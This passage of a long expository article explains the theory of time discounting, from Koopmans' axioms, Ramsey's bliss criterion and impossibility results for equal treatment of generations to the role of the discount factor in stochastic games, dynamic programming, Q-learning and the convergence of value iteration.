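The logarithmic example violates this condition. A person with those preferences prefers 1 in the second period to 0.5 in the first if nothing comes after the second period, but prefers the 0.5 if about 4.6 per period follows forever.

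Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a simplified derivation that relies mainly on this condition and stationarity. They begin with programmes that become constant after some period T.

The first step is to show that utility is a sum. By stationarity, independence for periods 1 and 2 carries over to periods 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, and so on. Stationarity also makes the ranking of what follows any period independent of what came before. A theorem that William Gorman published in 1968 then implies that trade-offs within any group of periods are independent of all the others, and that a sum can represent the ranking:

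v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + v_T(x_T) + (a term for the constant remainder)

Each period has its own function. These functions are unique except that we may add a constant to each and multiply them all by the same positive number.

Stationarity requires the ranking of two programmes to stay the same when we put a shared first period in front of both. This moves x₁ to period 2, where its function is v₂, x₂ to period 3, and so on, so v₂, v₃, v₄, … must rank programmes exactly as v₁, v₂, v₃, … do. By the uniqueness just mentioned, each function in the first list is the same positive number γ times its counterpart in the second, so v₂ = γv₁, v₃ = γv₂ and so on. Writing u for v₁ gives vₜ = γᵗ⁻¹u.

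It remains to show that γ is below 1. Let R(a) be the value of consuming a forever, on a scale where some reference level has u = 0 and R = 0. The first period contributes u(a), and the rest is the same programme one period later, so

R(a) = u(a) + γR(a)

If γ were 1, u(a) would be 0 for every a, so the first period would never matter, which violates sensitivity. For any other γ, R(a) = u(a)/(1 − γ).

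If γ were above 1, this formula would give a higher u a lower R. For example, let γ be 2, and let cake have a utility of 1 and bread 0. Bread forever is worth 0, and cake forever is worth −1. But cake for T days followed by bread forever is worth 2ᵀ − 1, which is positive for every T. This person prefers bread forever to cake forever, but would rather start with any finite number of days of cake than have only bread. Bleichrodt and colleagues exclude such preferences with a condition they call *tail robustness*. If a programme is better or worse than β forever, it must remain so when β replaces everything after a sufficiently distant date.

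So γ is below 1. The final step extends the formula from programmes that become constant to all the others, and the utility of a programme is

U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = Σ γᵗ⁻¹u(xₜ)

Only one value of γ fits a given ranking, and u is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. Koopmans therefore derived the cardinal scale that Samuelson had assumed.

The theorem doesn't determine how large γ is. People with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.999 both satisfy every axiom, though in the take-or-invest example the first would take and the second would invest. The axioms limit γ only if consumption can keep growing. If it can grow by 3% per period and utility is proportional to consumption, γ must be below 1/1.03, or about 0.971, because otherwise the discounted sum of utility is infinite.

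### Are periods separable?

The independence conditions exclude ordinary links between periods, such as the one in Samuelson's example of wine and milk. John Hicks objected in 1965 that how much someone would give up now for more consumption in a later period should depend on what they expect to consume just before and after that period. Additive utility rules out this dependence. Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey wrote in 1984 that the only reason to study the additive case was that it is easy to work with.

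One reply is to choose longer periods. If a period is a year instead of a day, most links between one meal and the next fall inside a single period, where u can take any form. But habits that last for years would still cause problems.

Another reply is to keep only the limited independence of 1960. The recursive form still gives consistent plans as long as the person's ranking doesn't change over time, and it avoids some strange results of a constant γ. Becker and Boyd point out that a consumer with a constant discount rate who faces a fixed interest rate will try to save or borrow without limit unless the two rates are equal. If households have different discount factors, the most patient one eventually owns all the capital. A discount factor that varies with consumption can prevent both results. But even limited independence excludes cases where past consumption changes present tastes.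 In an example by Mukul Majumdar, the satisfaction from each period depends on everything consumed before it, and no aggregator can represent such preferences.

In 1986, Epstein allowed the trade-off between two periods to depend on the whole programme, but only through its total utility. The weights are still powers of a discount factor between 0 and 1, but that factor now depends on the programme's total utility. Geometric weights are therefore compatible with some dependence between periods.

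### How much does continuity assume?

What continuity requires depends on how one measures the distance between programmes. Consider a programme that gives nothing for n periods and then 1 forever. Koopmans' 1960 measure is the largest difference in any period, so the distance between this programme and nothing forever is 1 for every n. Under the strong form of continuity that Zdun uses, the programme gets closer to nothing forever as n grows, so its score must approach the score of nothing forever. With a finite number of periods, the same sequences of programmes converge under both measures.

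The strong form therefore builds in some short-sightedness, as Koopmans was the first to observe. Diamond showed in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) that no utility function that is continuous in this sense and always rises with consumption can treat all periods equally. The economist Charles Sawyer rejected part of this kind of short-sightedness as implausible, because it would lead people to exchange all consumption after some date for an arbitrarily small amount now. Exponential discounters make such exchanges. With γ = 0.9 and utility proportional to consumption, a person would give up 1 unit of consumption per step forever, starting 88 steps from now, for 0.001 units today.

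The objection has less force against the 1960 theorem, because Koopmans' measure doesn't treat differences in the distant future as small. He still derived impatience by combining continuity under that measure with his other postulates. Anyone who drops even this weaker continuity to avoid impatience must accept sudden reversals like the one in the undiscounted sum, where any permanent gain, however tiny, outweighs a large single loss.

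Koopmans' version had a different problem. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that, because he required U to rank every possible programme, his axioms imply that u has an upper limit, even without the postulate of a best and a worst programme. Suppose u(x) = x and γ = 0.5. The programme 2, 4, 8, 16, … then has an infinite discounted sum, because each period adds 2. Every programme with an infinite sum must rank above every programme with a finite sum. There is no best programme with a finite sum, since any such programme can be improved slightly, and there is no worst programme with an infinite sum. But Koopmans also assumed that the scores fill an unbroken interval, so some score must mark the boundary between the two groups. That score would have to belong to the best programme with a finite sum or the worst with an infinite sum. Since neither exists, u(x) = x is inconsistent with his axioms.

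Bleichrodt and colleagues solve this problem by applying the axioms to fewer programmes. They require continuity only among programmes that are constant after a given date. Any other programme must be exactly as good as some constant one and must satisfy tail robustness. They prove that a programme meets both conditions if and only if its discounted sum is finite, so u no longer needs an upper limit. However, tail robustness explicitly assumes that a sufficiently distant future has little effect on preferences, which is already close to the conclusion that γ is below 1.

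### Does the theorem justify discounting?

Koopmans' axioms describe a ranking, and a person whose ranking satisfies all of them could still be wrong to discount. To conclude that we *ought* to be impatient, we would also need a reason to think that a good ranking must satisfy the axioms.

Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, offers such a reason. Suppose that only the first generation can invest, and that each unit it gives up produces a small benefit for each of infinitely many later generations. Without discounting, each unit lost brings an infinite total gain, so the first generation should increase any sacrifice short of its entire income, which Arrow finds unacceptable.

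Because real investment opportunities recur, Arrow also considers a model in which every generation can invest. Without discounting, the best share of income to save is 1/θ, where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Estimates put θ at 1.5 or less, so the best share is at least two thirds. Arrow concludes that treating all generations equally demands too much of each, and tentatively suggests a rate of pure time preference of about 1% a year, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 years. His argument depends on a moral judgment about how much sacrifice is reasonable, which Koopmans' axioms don't contain.

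Koopmans proved that no utility function over all programmes can be neutral about timing and also satisfy his postulates, but he didn't think this showed that discounting is right. Arrow quotes him as holding "an ethical preference for neutrality" between generations. In the proceedings *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans treated the theorem as a technical difficulty for anyone with that preference.

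Koopmans argued in his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), that one should not settle the question of discounting before seeing what a given rate leads people to do. He compared two simple economies. In the first, people can build up capital, but discounting denies later generations a permanently higher level of consumption because providing it would require large sacrifices now. He called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

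In the second economy, people live on a fixed stock of a resource they cannot replace, and everyone dies when it runs out. Without discounting, the best plan gives everyone who lives before that date an equal share. With discounting, earlier people consume more and the resource runs out sooner, so some people who would have lived under equal sharing never live.

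## Can endless futures be ranked without discounting?

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save if every generation counts equally. This was nine years before Samuelson published his formula. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. But if people enjoy life in every year, total enjoyment over an endless future is infinite under many plans, so he had to compare something other than totals.

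### Ramsey's shortfall from bliss

Ramsey assumed that wealth can raise enjoyment only up to some finite maximum, which he called Bliss, or B. If E(t) is the enjoyment at time t, net of the burden of work, the best plan is the one with the smallest total shortfall:

∫₀^∞ (B − E(t)) dt

This total is finite if the nation reaches bliss or approaches it quickly enough. In the take-or-invest example, if 2 per step is the most anyone can get, investing falls short by 2 for nine steps, a total of 18. Taking falls short by 1 at every step forever, so its total shortfall is infinite and investing is better.

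Under the best plan, the amount saved per year multiplied by the marginal utility of money equals bliss (B) minus present enjoyment. John Maynard Keynes suggested a way to see why, and Ramsey illustrated it with a family that earns £500 a year, spends £200 and saves £300. Its enjoyment is 3, bliss is 8, and spending an extra pound would add 1/60. But the family would then save only £299, delaying its whole progress towards bliss by 1/300 of a year. That delay reduces its total enjoyment by (8 − 3)/300, which is also 1/60, so the family gains nothing by changing its plan.

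Saving £300 out of £500 is a rate of 60%, and Ramsey admitted that his rule requires far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. He said his most serious omission was the possibility that wars and earthquakes could destroy people's savings.

The method works only if some plan gets close enough to bliss, the maximum level of utility. If two plans both stay 1 below bliss forever after the first year, both total shortfalls are infinite, so the method can't rank them even if one is better in the first year. Koopmans later replaced bliss with the highest level of utility an economy can sustain indefinitely. In his paper for *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he found that a best path exists in his growth model at a discount rate of zero, but not at any negative rate.

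Negative discount rates matter because Koopmans added up utility per person. Suppose the population grows by 1% a year and every person counts equally. Each generation then has 1% more weight than the one before, which amounts to a discount rate of about −1%. In this model, a planner can weight generations equally but can't weight people equally if the population grows forever.

In other problems, no plan is best even with a discount rate of zero. Lattimore and Hutter's agent can collect a single reward, which grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on with each step it waits. Without discounting, waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

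### Why no utility function can treat all periods equally

A general theory would compare any two streams, whatever economy produced them. Economists have asked whether a ranking can meet three conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two streams, either one is better or they are equally good.
- *Equal treatment*: swapping the rewards of two periods leaves a stream equally good.
- *The Pareto condition*: raising the reward in one period, without lowering any other, makes a stream better.

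Diamond proved that no continuous ranking can both treat all periods equally and satisfy the Pareto condition. The proof is short for the strong form of continuity, under which differences in the distant future hardly matter. Equal treatment makes a single reward of 1 worth the same in every period. As the reward moves further into the future, the stream approaches one with no rewards, so continuity implies that a reward of 1 today is worth nothing. This contradicts the Pareto condition.

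The argument fails under Koopmans' weaker continuity condition, because his measure of distance doesn't shrink as the reward moves further into the future. The theorem still holds. Lauwers (2014) notes in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* that Diamond credited it to Menahem Yaari. One proof starts by turning the ranking into a utility function. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, continuity makes every stream as good as some constant stream, whose level can serve as the original stream's score. But Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no such scores can exist, even without assuming continuity.

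Their proof uses streams of 0s and 1s:

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 in period n if qₙ is below r, and a 0 otherwise.
2. Let y(r) be the same stream with a single 0 changed to a 1. It is better than x(r), so there is a gap between their scores.
3. Take any larger number s. The stream x(s) has every 1 in x(r) and infinitely many more, while y(r) has only one more. After at most one swap of two periods in y(r), x(s) is at least as high in every period and higher in some. So x(s) scores above y(r), and the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r.
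4. Every real number r therefore has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be as many fractions as real numbers. But there are more real numbers than fractions.

### A ranking that nobody can write down

A ranking doesn't need scores, and in 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a complete ranking with equal treatment and the Pareto condition exists. He started from an incomplete rule, under which one stream beats another if rearranging finitely many of its rewards makes it at least as high as the other in every period and higher in some. He then extended this rule to a complete ranking, using a theorem that relies on the Axiom of Choice. This axiom lets mathematicians assume that they can choose one member from each set in any collection, even when they have no rule for choosing. We therefore can't learn from Svensson's proof how the complete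 ranking orders the streams that the first rule couldn't compare.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that this defect is unavoidable. Suppose we create two streams of 0s and 1s by tossing a fair coin for every period, and suppose the ranking is *measurable*, meaning that there is a definite probability that the first stream is better. Swapping rewards within either stream doesn't change which is better, so the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law implies that this probability is 0 or 1. The two streams are interchangeable, so the second is just as likely to be better. The probabilities can't both be 1, so both are 0, and the streams are almost certainly equally good.

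Reversing the first coin toss in one stream produces another random stream of coin tosses, so the new stream is also almost certainly as good as the other stream. But by the Pareto condition, the new stream is strictly better or worse than the original. The ranking therefore cannot be measurable.

In 1970 Robert Solovay described a version of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. It keeps the usual axioms but replaces the Axiom of Choice with a weaker one that is enough for almost all of formal economics. In Solovay's version, no complete ranking meets both conditions. Zame also proved that even with the full Axiom of Choice, nobody can explicitly define a ranking and prove that it meets them.

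Zame also argued, incorrectly, that any ranking with equal treatment leaves almost all pairs of streams tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen's correction, also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, gives a counterexample: a ranking with equal treatment that strictly ranks almost every pair. Zame had used a step that is valid only for measurable rankings. In his main proofs he assumes measurability in order to refute it, so those proofs still hold.

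Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar result without probability. He used an infinite set of dates to cut time into blocks, and compared a stream that gives 1 in the odd blocks with one that gives 1 in the even blocks. Deleting the first date turns odd blocks into even ones, which typically reverses the comparison. Lauwers showed that for any such set, deleting suitable dates changes whether the odd-block stream is ranked worse. A complete ranking would thus sort the infinite sets of dates into two classes, with every infinite set having infinite subsets in both. Proving that such a classification exists, called a non-Ramsey set after the same Frank Ramsey, also requires more than Solovay's weaker axioms. Lauwers's proof assumes only that a stream ranks higher when it is improved in infinitely many periods.

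### Overtaking

A usable rule that satisfies equal treatment and the Pareto condition must therefore leave some pairs of streams unranked. In 1965 Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed such a rule, the overtaking criterion, which David Gale also used in his work on economic growth. One stream overtakes another if its running total becomes larger at some step and stays larger. In take-or-invest, investing has the larger total at every step after the 18th, so it overtakes taking. This comparison doesn't require a maximum like Ramsey's.

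The criterion has difficulty with rewards that alternate:

| Steps so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total of 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average difference so far | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The first stream's running total is never smaller than the second's, but the two totals keep becoming equal, so the first stream doesn't overtake the second. A looser version of the criterion requires only that, from some point on, a stream's total is never smaller than the other's, and it ranks the first stream higher.

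Both versions fail on a slightly different example. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, considers an agent that can receive either 2, 0, 2, 0, … or c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The first stream's running total minus the second's alternates between 2 − c and −c. If c is between 0 and 2, each stream is ahead at every other step, forever. The problem therefore has no overtaking-optimal policy, even though it has only three states and two actions.

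Two methods settle both cases. The first is to average the differences. For the streams in the table this average approaches 1/2. The second is to discount the rewards and let γ approach 1. The discounted difference is

1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1+γ)

which also approaches 1/2. In Jonsson's example both methods give 1 − c, so the agent should take the 2 immediately if c is below 1 and delay if c is above 1. Comparing streams by the average difference between their running totals is called *average overtaking*, a criterion that Arthur Veinott introduced in 1966.

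The advantage of 1/2 may look like impatience, since the second stream in the table is the first with each pair of neighbouring rewards swapped. Equal treatment as defined above covers only finitely many swaps. Some economists have extended it to cases like this one, which makes the two streams equally good. But Lauwers shows that this extension conflicts with the Pareto condition and stationarity, Koopmans' requirement that adding the same first period to two streams leaves their ranking unchanged.

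The conflict appears in the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Delaying it by one step gives 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and delaying it again gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. If the first delay leaves the stream's value unchanged, then by stationarity so does the second. But the final stream is the original without its first reward, so the two delays together lower the value by 1. If both delays lower it by the same amount, each lowers it by 1/2.

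### Jonsson's axioms

Jonsson asks whether other rules could work without discounting. He begins with five conditions on a ranking, which may leave some pairs unranked:

1. The Pareto condition holds.
2. Swapping two rewards makes no difference.
3. Suppose we replace all rewards after step n with 0 in both streams. If the first is then better for every sufficiently large n, it is at least as good in full.
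4. Stationarity holds.
5. Adding the same stream of rewards to both sides leaves their ranking unchanged.

A stationary policy that is at least as good as every other stationary policy under such a ranking must also be optimal under average overtaking. Jonsson then adds two conditions, that the ranking compare every pair of streams that stationary policies can produce and that it be continuous in a suitable sense. On those streams, average overtaking is the only ranking that meets all seven conditions.

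It can compare all these streams because, in a Markov decision process with finitely many states, the expected rewards under a stationary policy consist of a repeating cycle plus a part that dies away exponentially. Of two policies, the one with the higher long-run average reward ranks higher. If their averages are equal, the differences between their cycles cancel out over a common period, so the difference between their running totals settles into a cycle. The policies are then ranked by the average of that cycle.

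There are only finitely many stationary policies, so these comparisons find a best one for each starting state. Earlier work by David Blackwell and Veinott implies that, with finitely many states and actions, one stationary policy is best from every starting state, even compared with policies that change over time. The impossibility theorems don't apply here because they concern rankings of all possible streams, including those that never settle into a pattern.

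### Discounting with protection for the future

Geir Asheim, Tapan Mitra and Bertil Tungodden instead kept a complete ranking and a discount factor, but changed how the present counts when it is better off than the future. Lauwers illustrates the problem with a forest. People can cut it moderately and get 0.25 per generation forever. Alternatively, n generations can let it grow and get 0.1 each, the next n can cut it down and get 1 each, and every later generation gets 0.

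To compare the plans, we multiply each discounted sum by 1−γ, so that a constant stream's score equals its value in each period. With γ = 0.99 and n = 79, destroying the forest scores about 0.30, and preserving it scores 0.25. Raising γ doesn't prevent this ranking, because for any higher γ below 1, some longer delay before the cutting makes destruction score about 0.30 again.

In Asheim and colleagues' *sustainable* rule, the score S of a stream depends on whether the first generation is worse or better off than the future:

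S(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = (1−γ)u(x₁) + γS(x₂, x₃, …) if u(x₁) ≤ S(x₂, x₃, …)

S(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = S(x₂, x₃, …) if u(x₁) > S(x₂, x₃, …)

A generation that is better off than its future adds nothing to the score. If people destroy the forest, every generation that benefits is better off than the endless zeros that follow, so the plan scores 0 and preservation ranks higher. But when rewards never fall over time, the rule gives the same ranking as ordinary discounting. In take-or-invest with γ = 0.9, taking still ranks above investing, so a present that is already poorer doesn't have to sacrifice for a richer future.

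The rule satisfies stationarity and Koopmans' continuity, but it gives up part of his independence condition. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and utility equals the reward. If every generation from the third on gets 1, the rule prefers giving the first two generations 0 and 0.75 over giving them 0.25 each. If every later generation gets 0.25 instead, the preference reverses, because the generation with 0.75 is now better off than those after it and the rule ignores its reward.

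More strangely, the rule scores the stream 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … at 0, the same as a stream of zeros, although every generation in the first stream is better off. It also doesn't treat generations equally, since it still discounts whenever later generations are richer.

### What critics and defenders conclude

Critics of pure time preference conclude that a planner should not give people less weight because they live later. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view". A person can still discount their own future, as Ramsey did in a talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) find no contradiction between that talk and his later 1928 paper, citing the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's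 suggestion that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate and the paper a public one.

Defenders of discounting conclude that equal weights require too much sacrifice from people and conflict with Koopmans' postulates. Ramsey's saving rate of 60% supports the first objection, which Arrow raised.

Lauwers replies that an unbiased planner should accept an incomplete ranking, and that Arrow's argument assumes later generations will be no poorer. If growth turns to decline, discounting favors the generations that are already better off. The choice of rate also has large effects. A dollar invested today must return about $16 after 200 years to be worthwhile at a discount rate of 1.4%, but about $206 at 2.7%. John Ferejohn and Talbot Page concluded in 1978 that the search for a fair rate is futile, and proposed using principles of fairness between generations to rule out the worst plans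 before discounting the rest.

Critics can also answer the problem of infinite totals by pointing to the possibility of extinction. If humanity has a constant 0.1% chance of dying out each year, a planner who cares equally about everyone who will live should still use a discount factor of 0.999, as for a robot that may break down. Expected total utility is then finite as long as yearly utility has an upper limit.

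## Why do dynamic programming and reinforcement learning use a discount factor?

A constant chance of extinction gives a planner a reason to discount even if every generation counts equally. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, modeled the same kind of risk in games that may end after any step. The players value late winnings as much as early ones, but are less likely to receive the late ones. Later researchers used the discount factor for other reasons, such as to calculate the present value of income or to keep a sum finite.

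### Shapley's games

A game of this kind has finitely many states. In each state, two players choose their moves at the same time, and the first wins from the second an amount that depends on the state and both moves. The game then either ends or continues in some state, with probabilities that also depend on the current state and moves. Because the probability of ending is never zero, play ends after finitely many steps with probability 1 and each player's expected total payoff is finite, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* explains.

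Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, reworks the argument in modern notation. Let s be the smallest probability of ending, over all states and pairs of moves, and let M be the largest amount that can change hands in one step. The chance that the game is still running after t steps is at most (1−s)ᵗ, so the expected total is at most

M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + … = M/s

If s is 0.1 and M is 5, neither player can expect to win more than M/s = 50. This bound is the formula R/(1−γ) for a constant reward, with M in place of R and 1−s in place of γ.

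Shapley proved that every state has a definite value and that each player has a stationary strategy that secures it. If the second player has only one move in every state, the game is a Markov decision process with a chance of ending at each step. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966) later dropped the condition that play must end.

### Bellman, Howard and Blackwell

Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a method for solving problems that require many successive decisions. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) bases it on the *principle of optimality*: whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it leads to. Someone who chooses between two actions 20 times has more than a million sequences to compare. With dynamic programming, they only need to find the best action for each state and number of steps remaining.

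Bellman also considered endless processes, but his examples give finite totals without a discount factor. In one, someone repeatedly divides a quantity between two uses. Each use consumes a fixed share of what it receives, so less remains to divide each time. In another, a gold-mining machine may break beyond repair whenever its owner uses it.

Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, has no discount factor either. The paper grew out of the problem of when to inspect and replace the parts of an ageing machine. The total reward over N steps keeps growing with N, so Bellman studied its growth rate. He proved that under the best decisions the total is approximately N times a constant r, whatever the starting state. His proof requires every action to give at least some fixed positive probability of moving from any state to any other. He noted that weaker conditions would do, as long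 as the states form one interlinked system. If a process ran on one of two machines and could never switch between them, and one machine earned 1 per step and the other 2, r would depend on the starting machine.

Ronald Howard's 1960 book, *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, covered both discounted and undiscounted problems. In the abstract of his 1962 paper *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, reprinted by Celebratio Mathematica, David Blackwell specifies a discount factor β below 1, "so that the value of unit income n days in the future" is βⁿ. The discount factor here measures what later income is worth today, as in a business calculation, and the process can go on forever. Blackwell credits Howard with solving the discounted problem and calls the case β = 1 "substantially more difficult". He studied that case by letting β approach 1, which led to his theorem that some policy is optimal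 for every β close enough to 1.

### From planning to learning

Bellman and Howard assumed that the planner knows every reward and transition probability, but a learning program has to work from experience. In 1988 Richard Sutton analysed *temporal-difference learning*, in which a program corrects each prediction by comparing it with the next one, without waiting for the final outcome.

Sutton uses discounting because some outcomes never become final. His example is predicting the total return from a company's stock. Nobody learns the total unless the company goes out of business, and the total can be infinite if the company earns income every year forever. He describes γ as setting how far ahead the prediction reaches.

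Let zₜ be the discounted sum of the rewards after time t. Then

zₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + … = rₜ₊₁ + γzₜ₊₁

Accurate predictions P must satisfy the same equation, so the program can use rₜ₊₁ + γPₜ₊₁ − Pₜ as its error. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program predicts a discounted sum of 10. It then receives a reward of 1 and predicts 9.5 for the rest. The error is 1 + 8.55 − 10 = −0.45, so it should lower its first prediction slightly. This works because, under exponential weights, moving back one step multiplies the weight of every later reward by the same γ. Under hyperbolic weights, each future reward would need a different multiplier, so the program could not correct a prediction using only the next reward and prediction. Sutton credits Ian Witten with first proposing this kind of correction for discounted sums, in 1977.

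Christopher Watkins connected this work to dynamic programming. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, he recalls reading a 1983 paper by Andrew Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson, wanting a theory that would explain why their algorithm worked, and finding it in a 1962 book by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. His thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), treats reinforcement learning as dynamic programming that an agent carries out step by step without knowing the transition probabilities.

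Watkins's thesis introduced *Q-learning*. The algorithm stores a number Q(s,a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the discounted sum of rewards from taking a in s and then acting as well as possible. After each step it moves this number part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where r is the reward received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Watkins sketched a proof that the estimates converge. Peter Dayan pointed out that the sketch didn't establish convergence with probability 1, and in 1992 he and Watkins published a proof that did.

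### Did the formula come from economics?

The discounted sum in these models has the same form as Samuelson's, and zₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γzₜ₊₁ is a case of Koopmans' recursive form. Koopmans' 1960 article appeared too late to influence Shapley's paper or Bellman's early work. Samuelson's 1937 article could have influenced them, but Bellman's 1957 paper cites only four works by Bellman and one by Dreyfus. Sutton's 1988 paper cites neither Samuelson nor Koopmans, and Watkins traces his framework to Bellman and Dreyfus.

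Bellman knew some economics. He published in *Econometrica*, and his 1954 survey cites a study of inventories by Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak, so an indirect influence is possible. Dewanto and Gallagher cite Samuelson when they explain why someone might discount, but a citation from 2021 is not evidence of what Bellman or Blackwell had read. The two fields share a formula, but these papers don't show that one took it from the other. Both could have started from compound interest, which is much older.

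### Discounting as a chance of survival

Shapley's model suggests an exact connection between ending and discounting. Suppose an agent collects r₀ now, and that after every step the process continues with probability γ and stops with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does. To collect rₜ, the agent must get past t of these chances, which happens with probability γᵗ. If T is the number of rewards it collects before the process stops, its expected undiscounted total is

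E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)] = Σ P(T > t) · rₜ = Σ γᵗrₜ

If the rewards are random, rₜ is the expected reward at step t. Each policy then has the same score under both descriptions, so the same policies are best.

The average lifetime is then the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). In take-or-invest, investing is better with an effective horizon of 14 steps but not with a fixed lifetime of 14 steps, because an agent that lives 14 steps *on average* has about a 35% chance of living longer and collecting more of the doubled rewards.

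The discounted sum and the undiscounted total before a random stop agree only on average. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, the discounted sum is always 10. The undiscounted total averages 10 but has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so a risk-averse person would not regard the two as equivalent.

The connection also fails if the agent's actions affect the risk, as they do in Bellman's gold-mining problem. The owner of a gold-mining machine has two mines, Anaconda and Bonanza. Suppose each holds a single load of gold, 10 units in Anaconda and 20 in Bonanza. The machine has a 90% chance of extracting the load from Anaconda and a 50% chance of extracting the load from Bonanza. If it fails, it breaks and mines nothing more.

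- Anaconda first: 0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 18
- Bonanza first: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 14.5

The owner should start with Anaconda. Bellman's rule is to divide the expected gain from each mine by the chance of losing the machine there, which gives 9/0.1 = 90 for Anaconda and 10/0.5 = 20 for Bonanza. A model that applied one fixed discount factor γ to the expected loads would score 9 + 10γ for starting with Anaconda and 10 + 9γ for starting with Bonanza, so it would favor Bonanza for every γ below 1. Bellman warns that a rule as simple as his does not work in more complicated problems.

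A model can allow for this by giving each state and action its own chance of survival, as Shapley's did. The expected total is still finite as long as all these chances are below a single number less than 1. Economists also study discount factors that change with outside conditions and sometimes exceed 1. According to QuantEcon, a collection of computational economics teaching materials, the theory requires their long-run geometric average to be below 1. A factor that alternates between 0.9 and 1.05 meets this condition, because every two steps multiply the weight by 0.945.

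### Why repeated updates reach one answer

Blackwell and Watkins both needed to find the best policy, and γ below 1 makes a simple method work. *Value iteration* starts with any guess V(s) for the value of each state and replaces every guess using the update

(BV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. A *sweep* updates every state once.

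Suppose two people start with different guesses, V and W, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. Then V(s′) is at most W(s′) + d everywhere. The probabilities of the next states add up to 1, so for each action the bracket under V exceeds the bracket under W by at most γd. The same is then true of the best action, which gives

(BV)(s) ≤ (BW)(s) + γd for every s

Exchanging V and W gives the same bound in the other direction, so after one sweep the two sets of guesses differ by at most γd. Such an update is called a *contraction*. Kalogiannis gives the same proof for Shapley's games, where the difference shrinks by the factor 1−s.

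The contraction guarantees a single answer. If the update left two sets of values unchanged, the distance D between them would satisfy D ≤ γD. Since γ < 1, D must be 0, so the two sets are the same. The contraction also guarantees that repeated sweeps converge to this answer. If the first sweep changes no value by more than c, the second changes none by more than γc, and the limit keeps shrinking by a factor of γ with each sweep. The changes to any value therefore total at most c/(1−γ), so the values converge, and another sweep would leave the values they converge to unchanged.

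These are also the best achievable values. If every guess starts at 0, then after n sweeps V(s) is the best discounted total over n steps. All later rewards together are worth at most γⁿR/(1−γ), where R is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and this bound goes to zero as n grows. Once the program has the right values, it can act optimally by choosing an action that gives the maximum in each state.

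The simplest example has one state, one action and a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the update is V ← 1 + 0.9V, and the correct value of V is 10.

| Sweeps | Value, starting from 0 | Value, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 91 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 41.4 |
| 44 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 9.9997 | 10.002 |

### The cost of looking further ahead

After n sweeps, the largest error is at most γⁿ times the original error. To guarantee a hundredfold reduction, we need γⁿ ≤ 0.01, or n ≥ ln 100 / ln(1/γ). This takes 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999, which is 4.4 to 4.6 times the effective horizon. Extending the horizon tenfold therefore requires about ten times as many sweeps for the same guarantee. Dewanto and Gallagher found a similar trade-off in tests of Q-learning, where higher discount factors slowed convergence and lower ones led to policies that were worse in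 the long run.

*Revisiting Value Iteration* (Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann, 2025) credits Howard with proving that the error shrinks at least as fast as γⁿ and, in the worst case, no faster. The one-state example is such a case, but its slow convergence wouldn't affect decisions. If every value is too high by the same amount, every action looks better by the same amount, so the choice between them doesn't change.

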